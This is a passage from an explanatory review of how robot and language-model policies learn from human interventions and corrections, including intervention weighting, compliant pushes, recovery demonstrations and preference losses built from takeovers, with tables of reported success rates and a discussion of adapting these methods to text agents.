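| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Turning a pen in a robot hand | about 90 | 88 | 43 | 79 |
| Turning a pen in a robot hand | about 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Two-legged walking | about 110 | 109 | 107 | 113 |
| Two-legged walking | about 20 | 103 | 19 | 20 |
| One-legged hopping | about 110 | 109 | 94 | 87 |
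| One-legged hopping | about 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

With strong experts, imitation sometimes did as well as RLIF. With weak experts, RLIF did far better when the expert intervened at the right times. With random timing, that advantage disappeared in the pen and walking tasks but not in hopping. The simulated experts could be poor at the task and still have a good value function for deciding when to intervene, and results got worse when that function was less accurate. People may have the same combination of skills, since noticing a mistake is often easier than fixing it, but this is an assumption built into the simulation.

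The intervention rule also doesn't explain, on its own, why the students surpassed the weakest experts by so much. It compares the student's action with the expert's own, so a student that copied a weak expert exactly would rarely be interrupted, and training it to avoid interventions would do little to improve it.

Luo and colleagues also tried the method with a human operator and a real robot arm. The arm learned to insert a peg with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres, succeeding every time after six rounds and 20 minutes of training. It also learned to unfold a cloth, succeeding 95% of the time after seven rounds.

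### How much weight each part of a run should get

A run in which a person intervenes contains both the robot's actions and the person's. Human-gated DAgger discards the robot's actions. Mandlekar and colleagues argue that discarding them can change the student's behaviour so much that it starts making new mistakes. Their *intervention-weighted regression* keeps both but draws half of each training batch from the interventions. If the data contain 9,000 robot steps and 1,000 human ones, each human step counts nine times as much as a robot step.

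In the test, human operators used smartphones to control a simulated robot arm. One operator worked on threading a rod through a ring, and three worked on putting a pod into a coffee machine. Each operator began with 30 demonstrations and then collected three rounds of interventions. A comparison student trained on extra full demonstrations that contained about as many human-controlled steps as the interventions.

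| Training data | Threading, one operator (%) | Coffee machine, three operators (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Initial demonstrations | 58.0 | 52.0 |
| More full demonstrations | 76.7 | 64.9 |
| Interventions, without the robot's steps | 75.3 | 69.6 |
| Interventions and robot's steps, equal weights | 74.7 | – |
| Interventions and robot's steps, half of each batch from interventions | 87.3 | 87.5 |

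In threading, training on interventions worked no better than training on ordinary demonstrations until the researchers changed how the data was weighted. The weighted method also reached 87.3% in threading and 85.6% in coffee making when trained on data collected with policies from human-gated DAgger. Most of the gain therefore came from how training used the corrections, not from better corrections.

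The robot's steps just before a takeover probably include the mistake, so *Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022) gives them a low weight and the interventions a high one. Its system, Sirius, improved success rates over the best earlier methods by 8% in two simulated tasks and 27% in two real ones. It could also discard 85% of its stored data without doing worse, which suggests many of the stored steps added little.

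### Small pushes and abrupt takeovers

When a person takes over a robot arm that is pressing against something, the force can change suddenly. The person may need a moment to adjust, and those first movements go into the training data. In *Compliant Residual DAgger*, Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025) instead keep the student in control while the person pushes on a handle attached to the arm. The arm gives way like a spring with a stiffness of about 1,000 newtons per metre, so a steady push of 10 newtons, roughly the weight of a litre of water, moves it about a centimetre from the position the student commanded. The person can feel how the student is moving the arm and adjust the movement slightly.

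A small second network learns the difference between the student's action and the corrected one, and how hard the robot should press. When the robot works alone, it adds this difference to the original student's action.

The researchers compared pushes with full takeovers on two real tasks, standing up books that lay flat on a shelf and fitting a belt around two pulleys. The original students had trained on 150 demonstrations per task. Each correction method then supplied 50 episodes, and each resulting policy had 20 trials. With the same kind of second network, the success rates were:

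| Task | Before corrections (%) | Full takeovers (%) | Small pushes (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Books | 40 | 55 | 100 |
| Belt | 20 | 40 | 70 |

The difference for the belt is only six trials out of 20. But policies trained on takeovers also sometimes made large, jerky movements, such as pulling the fingers back before a book was standing, which fits the explanation that the takeovers disturbed the data.

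How the student learned from the corrections mattered just as much. Averaged over the types of correction, retraining the original network on all the data lowered success by 2 points for books and raised it by 5 for the belt. Fine-tuning it on the corrections alone lowered success by 30 points for books and 15 for the belt. The second network also had force information that the original lacked, and without that information the best policy for books scored 45 points lower. The second network's success doesn't show that small pushes would be enough with an ordinary student.

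Training the second network on more examples from just after an intervention began gave the best results on the book task. Including more examples from just before it began made the policy worse, which supports Liu and colleagues' decision to give those steps a low weight.

Another result seems to conflict with DAgger's use of repeated rounds. When the researchers updated the second network every ten episodes after an initial 20, the final policy always failed the book task, while training once on 50 episodes gave 100% success. The operator had to make larger and larger corrections as the updates went on. Mandlekar and colleagues found that collecting the same amount of data in one round instead of several lowered success by about 7% in their coffee task but made no clear difference in threading. DAgger's theory requires a stable learner as well as new data, and a small network can lose earlier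 skills as its data change.

### Going back before correcting

In *RaC*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) ask an operator who takes over, for example when a shirt has slipped off its hanger, to first return the robot to a position that was common in earlier demonstrations, rather than try to finish from the awkward one. The operator then completes the current step and ends the episode. Going back undoes some progress, so these movements are not optimal for the task, but they teach the student how to try again.

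The argument is that going back is easier to learn than completing a difficult step, because many positions are good enough to start from. Suppose an attempt at a step succeeds 60% of the time. If the student can always recover and makes up to three independent attempts, it completes the step with probability $1 - 0.4^3$, or about 94%. For a task with five such steps, the success rate rises from about 8% with one attempt per step to 72% with up to three. Real attempts may fail for the same reason each time, and some failures, such as a broken object, allow no second attempt.

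Hu and colleagues tested the method on three real tasks for a two-armed robot: hanging a shirt, sealing a container and packing a takeaway box. Each evaluation had 60 trials. On the shirt task, the method reached a 78.3% success rate with five hours of data. An earlier system had reached 75.0% on a similar task with about 89 hours of demonstrations, though it used a different robot and model. In the researchers' own comparison, the method did better than human-gated DAgger and needed at most half as much data as full demonstrations.

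Operators didn't often go back unless the researchers asked them to. In a simulated assembly task, ordinary interventions contained about three times as much correction as recovery, and in some rounds ten times as much. When operators were asked to go back, the ratio stayed between one and two. Ending the episode after the intervention also worked better than letting the student continue. The researchers think this is because the later states depend partly on what the person did, so the student is less likely to reach them alone.

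Policies from later rounds recovered and succeeded more often. Hu and colleagues compare this to language models that do better when they reason for longer. But the later policies also had more training data, so the correlation doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the extra attempts.

### Corrections alongside reinforcement learning

Large robot models now combine corrections with learning from their own successes and failures. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes one from the company Physical Intelligence. This *vision-language-action model* takes camera images and written instructions and outputs robot movements.

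A second model estimates how many steps remain until the task is complete. If the estimate falls from 500 to 400 over 50 steps, the robot has done 50 steps better than expected, and if it rises to 600 instead, the robot has done 150 steps worse. Training labels each action as positive or negative by comparing this difference with a threshold, and the robot later acts as if asked for a positive action. Human corrections are always labeled positive. The robot's own actions stay in the data with whatever label the estimate gives them, so there is no need to guess how many steps before a takeover were bad.

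For assembling cardboard boxes, the researchers collected 600 autonomous trials and 360 trials with interventions in each of two rounds. The number of boxes per hour fell after the first round but had doubled by the end of the second. The final policy had a success rate of about 90% for folding boxes and about 90% for labelling them. Because the researchers used both kinds of data, these results don't show how much the corrections contributed. On a simpler task, folding T-shirts and shorts, the robot's output rose by 50% over two rounds without any corrections.

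Amin and colleagues say that intervening disrupts the run and that even expert operators can't guarantee consistent quality or improve subtle things such as overall speed. They use corrections mainly to fix large mistakes and show the robot solutions it wouldn't find by itself, then rely on reinforcement learning for the details. Newer work on models of this kind includes *BEE* (2026), which also combines interventions with reinforcement learning on real robots, and *OopsieRecover* (2026), which aims to learn corrections that transfer.

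### How much people differ and how much work they do

These studies provide much less evidence about the operators than about the algorithms. In a user study on a real robot, *MILE* (2025) found that people intervened about 30–40% of the time. None of the studies here appears to report a measured reaction time, although Zhu and colleagues asked their expert to judge how delayed each intervention was.

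In Mandlekar and colleagues' coffee task, scores across three operators varied by about 9 to 10 points around the average with interventions and 8 points with full demonstrations. Interventions may therefore be no less consistent than full demonstrations, but three operators are too few to be sure.

Most comparisons measure effort by the number of steps the person controls, which leaves out the time spent watching a robot that needs no help. Hu and colleagues, for example, add fully autonomous successes to the training data without counting them towards the human budget. As the robot improves, watching takes up a larger share of the work, so counting only interventions understates the effort in later rounds.

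### Which findings could apply to text

Unlike a robot operator, a text reviser who notices a mistake late can still go back and correct it where it began, as Lyu and colleagues' teacher does. Lauffer and colleagues' takeovers came at random turns, regardless of where the student had gone wrong. None of the language-model studies discussed so far compares early and late corrections of the same mistake.

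Zeng and colleagues' agents learned more from critiques alone than from corrected actions alone, which partly tests the idea of learning from the fact that someone intervened. The test is only partial because a critique contains more information than a bare signal that something was wrong, and because the agents learned to write critiques rather than to avoid receiving them.

Weighting has the most direct support. Yakovleva and colleagues' student learned much more when trained on only the edited tokens, and Lauffer and colleagues' larger student did better when training masked its own turns. But masking all the student's turns doesn't test whether the steps just before a mistake should get less weight than earlier ones.

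D'Oosterlinck and colleagues compared revisions with fresh answers and found that small corrections are also useful for text. But text has no equivalent of a sudden change in force. The closest problem may be an abrupt change of style, and nobody appears to have tested whether smoothing the transition helps when the correction is otherwise unchanged.

Going back before correcting would mean leaving the mistake in the text, having the reviser point it out, and then trying again from an earlier step. Zeng and colleagues' combination of critiques and corrected actions comes close to this, and it worked better than corrected actions alone for their three smaller students. But in their setup, a message told the student that its action was wrong. A fair test would have to let the student find the mistake itself, because a language model may not detect an error in its arithmetic as readily as a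 robot can often detect that a shirt has fallen.

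## Can robot interventions be turned into preferences?

When a person takes over from a robot, the person's action replaces the one the robot was about to take. Each takeover therefore provides a comparison between two actions as well as a demonstration, and several recent methods train on that comparison with a preference loss. In most tests, these methods did better than methods that only imitated the person. But in one set of robot experiments, training with the preference loss worked better than imitation on corrections made before a mistake and worse on corrections made afterwards.

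### Extending a correction to predicted states

In human-gated DAgger, a takeover provides no labels for the states that the robot's mistake would have led to. Cai and colleagues fill this gap with predictions. Their driving experiments worked as follows:

1. Every ten steps, or one second, the student proposes an action, and a simulator predicts where the car will go if it keeps repeating that action. Dots on the screen show the path.
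2. If the path looks dangerous, the person takes over for the next ten steps.
3. At each of those steps, the student proposes an action that the car doesn't carry out. The simulator predicts the next $L$ states if the car did carry it out repeatedly.
4. The current state and each predicted state yield one preference pair. The person's current action is always the chosen item and the student's is the rejected one.

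With $L=4$, ten steps of human driving produce 50 pairs, but the person acted in only ten of those states. The method copies the person's action to the other 40.

Suppose the car is drifting to the right and the person steers left. Slightly further along the predicted path, steering left is still better than drifting. Further still, the car is off the road and should perhaps brake. A larger $L$ therefore covers more of the states that follow a mistake but makes more of the copied labels wrong. In the driving task, success rose as $L$ went from 2 steps to 4 (0.4 seconds), then levelled off and eventually fell.

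The paper's theorem expresses this trade-off as a bound on how much less reward the student $\pi$ earns than the person $\pi_h$:

$$J(\pi_h) - J(\pi) \le \frac{U}{1-\gamma}\,(D + 2\,\delta_{\text{dist}}), \qquad D = \sqrt{\frac{\beta M^2}{8} + \frac{\epsilon}{2\beta} + \frac{2(\log 2 + \beta M)}{\beta}\,\delta_{\text{pref}}}$$

- $D$ limits how far, on average, the student's choices differ from the person's in the states that the pairs cover.
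- $U$ is the recoverability $u$ in terms of reward. The discount factor $\gamma$ gives later rewards less weight, and $1/(1-\gamma)$ acts as the horizon. It is 100 steps when $\gamma = 0.99$.
- $\epsilon$ is the student's preference loss minus the loss the person's own policy would have on the same pairs.
- $\delta_{\text{pref}}$ measures how far the pairs differ from those that the person and the trained student would produce in the same states. It grows with $L$.
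- $\delta_{\text{dist}}$ is the distance between the states in the pairs and the states the student visits. A larger $L$ should reduce it.
- $M$ limits how much the log-probabilities of any two actions can differ, for both the person and the student.

The factor $U/(1-\gamma)$ plays the same role as $uT$ in DAgger's bound. But the theorem does not bound $\delta_{\text{dist}}$, and $D$ stays positive even with perfect labels and training. $D$ is at least 0.51 if $\beta = 0.1$, as in the experiments, and no action is more than 100 times as likely as another. The bound is loose because the difference that $D$ limits is at most 1.

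Still, the theorem links a low preference loss to a low rate of disagreement, because its ideal pairs take the rejected action from the *trained* student. DPO on stored pairs has no such link. In the earlier restaurant example, Student A usually writes the right word, "three", while Student C writes a word other than "three" or "two" 97% of the time. Yet with $\beta=0.1$, Cai and colleagues' loss, which resembles DPO without a reference model, is 0.52 for both students on the stored pair. If the rejected word came from each student's current output, Student C's would nearly always be one of the other words, which it is more likely to write than "three". With those words treated as a single action, the average loss would be 0.88 for Student C and 0.68 for Student A.

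Five university students tested the method with gamepads in simulated driving. After 10,000 steps, of which people controlled 2,900, the trained policies completed 76% of new routes. The best earlier method reached 46% with 4,900 human-controlled steps. The researchers then used a trained network as the expert to compare versions of the method:

| Training | Expert-controlled steps | Success (%) |
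| --- | --- | --- |
| Full method (imitation and preference losses) | 1,800 | 81 |
| Imitation loss only | 2,000 | 42 |
| Preference loss only | 5,800 | 4 |
| Imitating the expert's actions in the predicted states too | 1,900 | 36 |
| Full method with random rejected actions | 2,300 | 38 |

Copying labels into the predicted states helped only when the student was trained on them as preferences. This makes sense because a copied action that isn't right to imitate can still be better than the student's action, which is all a preference requires. The last row suggests that using the student's own mistakes as the rejected actions also matters. Each version collected its own interventions during training, so the differences are not due to the loss alone.

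Cai and colleagues assume that the expert always knows the best action. They also ran every experiment in simulation, where the next states are easy to predict, although predicting them with a simple model of the car's motion worked nearly as well (78%).

### Keeping the student running during a takeover

*Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies early intervention to real robot arms. In its method, PHIL, the operator wears a headset that shows the robot's planned motion in the room. The student plans a *chunk* of 30 actions, or 1.5 seconds, and replans every ten steps. If a plan looks wrong, the operator takes control before the robot carries it out.

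The student keeps planning in the background, or in *shadow*, during the takeover. Each unexecuted plan becomes the rejected item in a pair, and the next 30 actions the robot performs become the chosen item. If the operator takes over at step 100 and lets go at step 140, the student plans at steps 100, 110, 120 and 130. The method discards the last plan, on the assumption that the operator let go because it looked acceptable, and keeps three pairs. The chosen chunk that starts at step 120 ends with ten actions that the student took after the operator let go.

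Both chunks in a pair start from the same physical state, but only the pair at the start of the takeover begins in a state the student reached alone. The comparison also slightly favors the operator, who sees what happens during those 1.5 seconds and adjusts, while the student has to plan all 30 actions from the first camera images.

The researchers compared PHIL's preference loss with imitation, as in human-gated DAgger. They collected five episodes of *proactive* corrections with the headset and five of *reactive* corrections without it, where the operator saw only what the robot was doing. A mixed set combined two proactive and three reactive episodes. The table shows success rates over 25 trials per task.

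| Corrections | Loss | Banana (%) | Towel (%) | Carrot (%) | Lemon (%) | Average (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 36 | 24 | 4 | 0 | 16 |
| Reactive | Imitation | 56 | 48 | 24 | 20 | 37 |
| Reactive | Preference | 48 | 36 | 24 | 16 | 31 |
| Proactive | Imitation | 56 | 40 | 28 | 36 | 40 |
| Proactive | Preference | 56 | 68 | 52 | 40 | 54 |
| Mixed | Imitation | 60 | 52 | 36 | 60 | 52 |
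| Mixed | Preference | 16 | 20 | 0 | 12 | 12 |

On proactive corrections, the preference loss beat imitation by 14 points on average. On mixed corrections, it was 40 points worse, and the robot performed slightly worse than with no corrections. Imitation on the mixed set did nearly as well as the preference loss at its best. Each average comes from 100 trials and has a standard error of about 5 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the drop.

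The paper doesn't explain the collapse either, but the loss may be one reason. PHIL adds a supervised term for the original demonstrations but not for the corrections, so the student can lower its preference loss by moving away from the rejected plans without getting better at the chosen ones, as in likelihood displacement. Reactive and proactive corrections may also conflict, since some show the robot backing away from an object and others show it moving ahead.

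Over 120 successful episodes per type of correction, students trained by imitation on reactive corrections made 214 unnecessary recovery movements, while those trained on proactive corrections made 21. But the count leaves out failed episodes, so it doesn't show whether the students could still recover when they needed to.

### Making the rejected action again

A method can also generate the rejected action later, as long as it has a record of the state. For each third of a second of human control, *PreferenceFlow* (Tang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) generates what the original policy would have done from the same starting state. It uses the pairs of human and policy actions to train a separate scoring model, which nudges the policy's actions while the policy's weights stay fixed.

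On four real tasks of inserting plugs and connectors, the success rate was 69% without corrections, 84.5% when the policy imitated the interventions and 90.5% with the scoring model. The scoring model's lead over imitation was only 12 successes in 200 trials. Randomly swapping the chosen and rejected items in the pairs lowered the success rate to 63.5%, so the direction of the preference mattered.

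The scoring model may also have been able to learn the operator's style. It normally scores each action separately, and success fell to 77% when it could compare actions across a chunk. The researchers suspect that this version recognised human movement patterns instead of better actions, though they didn't test this directly. A model that compares a reviser's text with a student's could likewise learn to recognise the reviser's style instead of better writing.

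*TakeAD*, a driving method by Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), comes closest to combining DAgger's loop with preferences. A rule-based expert with perfect knowledge of the simulated traffic takes over for two seconds when it predicts a collision or when its steering differs sharply from the student's. The student first imitates its original data and all the takeovers so far, then trains on preferences from the newest takeovers, and the process repeats.

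During preference training, the rejected action is always the current student's most likely one. The loss reaches its minimum only when the expert's action is the most likely, so Student C could not minimize the loss while choosing another action. However, the loss can be close to its minimum when the wrong action is only slightly more likely than the expert's.

The original student completed 25.4% of 220 test routes. Imitating the takeovers raised this to 29.8%, preference training alone to 33.2%, and both together to 34.9%. Preference training alone therefore completed only about seven more routes than imitation alone. Repeated rounds helped more, raising the success rate to 40.8% after four rounds, but it then levelled off. The researchers attribute this plateau to the student's design, which makes it hard for the student to tell whether a traffic light is red.

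*Set-Supervised Diffusion Policy* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) assumes less about the person. It assumes that a region around the person's action contains some good actions, not that the action itself is perfect. It uses the rejected action only to set the size of this region. For example, if the person moves the gripper two centimetres from where the robot would have put it, the method might accept any position within one centimetre of where the person put it.

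### Learning from what happened before the takeover

A robot can't easily return to the state just before its mistake to see what a person would have done there. Xia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization*, therefore train a vision-language-action model with a loss based on KTO, which doesn't need preference pairs. They mark the robot's last ten actions before each takeover as undesirable and all other actions as desirable.

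This model outputs its movements as tokens, each standing for a small range of positions. An ordinary token loss treats a neighbouring range and a distant one as equally wrong, so the method turns the tokens back into movements and measures the physical error. Desirable actions get more weight when the student's actions are far from them, and undesirable actions get more weight when the student's actions are still close to them.

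On four simulated tasks with human corrections, success averaged 40.5% before training, 39% with imitation, about 44% with ordinary KTO and 48% with the new method. DPO averaged 37%, but its rejected actions were the student's predictions with random noise added, so this result is weak evidence of how DPO would perform on real corrections.

The gap was larger on a real robot that had to fit a square piece onto a stick. Each method trained on 20 runs with interventions and had 20 trials per setting:

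| Training | Usual setting (%) | Stick moved (%) | New tablecloth (%) | Stick in another colour (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 65 | 25 | 10 | 25 |
| Imitation | 65 | 10 | 10 | 25 |
| Preferences between whole runs | 75 | 40 | 20 | 45 |
| Xia and colleagues' method | 85 | 55 | 30 | 55 |

The comparison may understate how well imitation works, because the baseline appears to copy whole runs, including the robot's mistakes. Xia and colleagues' assumption is also crude. Ten actions take half a second on the real robot, so if the person takes longer than that to react, the method marks the mistake itself as desirable.

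*Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) also uses the stretch before a takeover. If the value estimates rank the robot's action above the person's at the moment of takeover, the method uses the size of that error to correct the estimates for the whole stretch.

Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, study what the timing of a takeover can reveal. Their data are 876 corrections that 120 people made to a robot arm as it picked up and placed objects. In preference pairs from after the intervention, they treat the person's path as better than the one the robot had planned. In pairs from before it, they treat each moment as better than the next, because they assume that the robot's behaviour gets steadily worse until the person steps in.

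Wang and Fitzgerald use the pairs to train a model that assigns a value to each moment, then test what the values can predict. Training on pairs that compared the person's path with the planned one point by point gave the best predictions of where the person wanted the object to go. The divergence between the predicted and true goal probabilities was 0.07 with these pairs, 0.16 with pairs from before the intervention and 0.70 with pairs of whole paths. Training on pairs from before the intervention gave better predictions of when the person would step in, with an average error of 0.94 seconds, compared with 1.18 for the point-by-point pairs. A model that combined the two kinds did well on both tests, including with people whose corrections were not in its training data.

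Every run in this test contained an intervention, so the model predicted when a person would step in but not whether they would. Wang and Fitzgerald also didn't use the values to train a robot. The pairs of states from before an intervention can't go directly into DPO, which compares two actions in the same state.

### Do preferences help more on longer tasks?

If preferences reduced compounding errors, their advantage over imitation should grow with the length of the task. PHIL's results on proactive corrections show no sign of this. The preference loss gained 0 and 28 points on the banana and towel tasks, which have one stage each. It gained 24 and 4 points on the carrot and lemon tasks, which have three stages each (in the lemon task, opening a drawer, putting the lemon inside and closing it). The average gain was 14 points for both lengths. Two tasks of each length are too few to rule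 out an effect, and the tasks differ in much more than length.

No study here varied task length while keeping difficulty fixed, or measured how often the trained student disagreed with the person on the student's own new runs. Tang and colleagues state that their method has no formal guarantee of better performance on long tasks.

### What a text version would look like

PHIL's method would be easy to adapt to a coding agent. A reviser reads each of the student's turns before it runs and either accepts it or writes a better one. After a rejection, the reviser keeps control, but the student still proposes a turn at every step. Each rejected proposal forms a pair with the reviser's replacement, and the student regains control when one of its proposals is good enough. Chen and Yuille's agents already learned from proposals that were never executed, but an expert had produced the entire history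 before each proposal.

A reviser who stops every mistake before it happens also keeps the student out of the states that follow mistakes, where DAgger needs labels. With software, the developer can keep the mistake out of the original files and still collect these labels by running the rejected turn in a copy and asking the reviser what to do next. This would replace the guesses in Cai and colleagues' method with real states and labels.

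Copying a correction into later states would rarely work for single words. A correction from "two" to "three" no longer fits once the student has written "Paris has two of". Copying could work for an agent that keeps repeating a mistake, like Zeng and colleagues' shopping agents, which kept searching and never bought anything. There, "Buy this one" might remain the better action for several turns.

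Xia and colleagues' unpaired labels are also mostly unnecessary for text, because a model can return to any earlier point in its history and try again. Their approach would be more useful for logs of agents at work, where some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone. The timing of a correction would be informative only if the reviser watched the agent as it worked. A reviser who reads a finished transcript could instead mark where the work started to go wrong, which is more direct evidence than the moment when someone chose to intervene.
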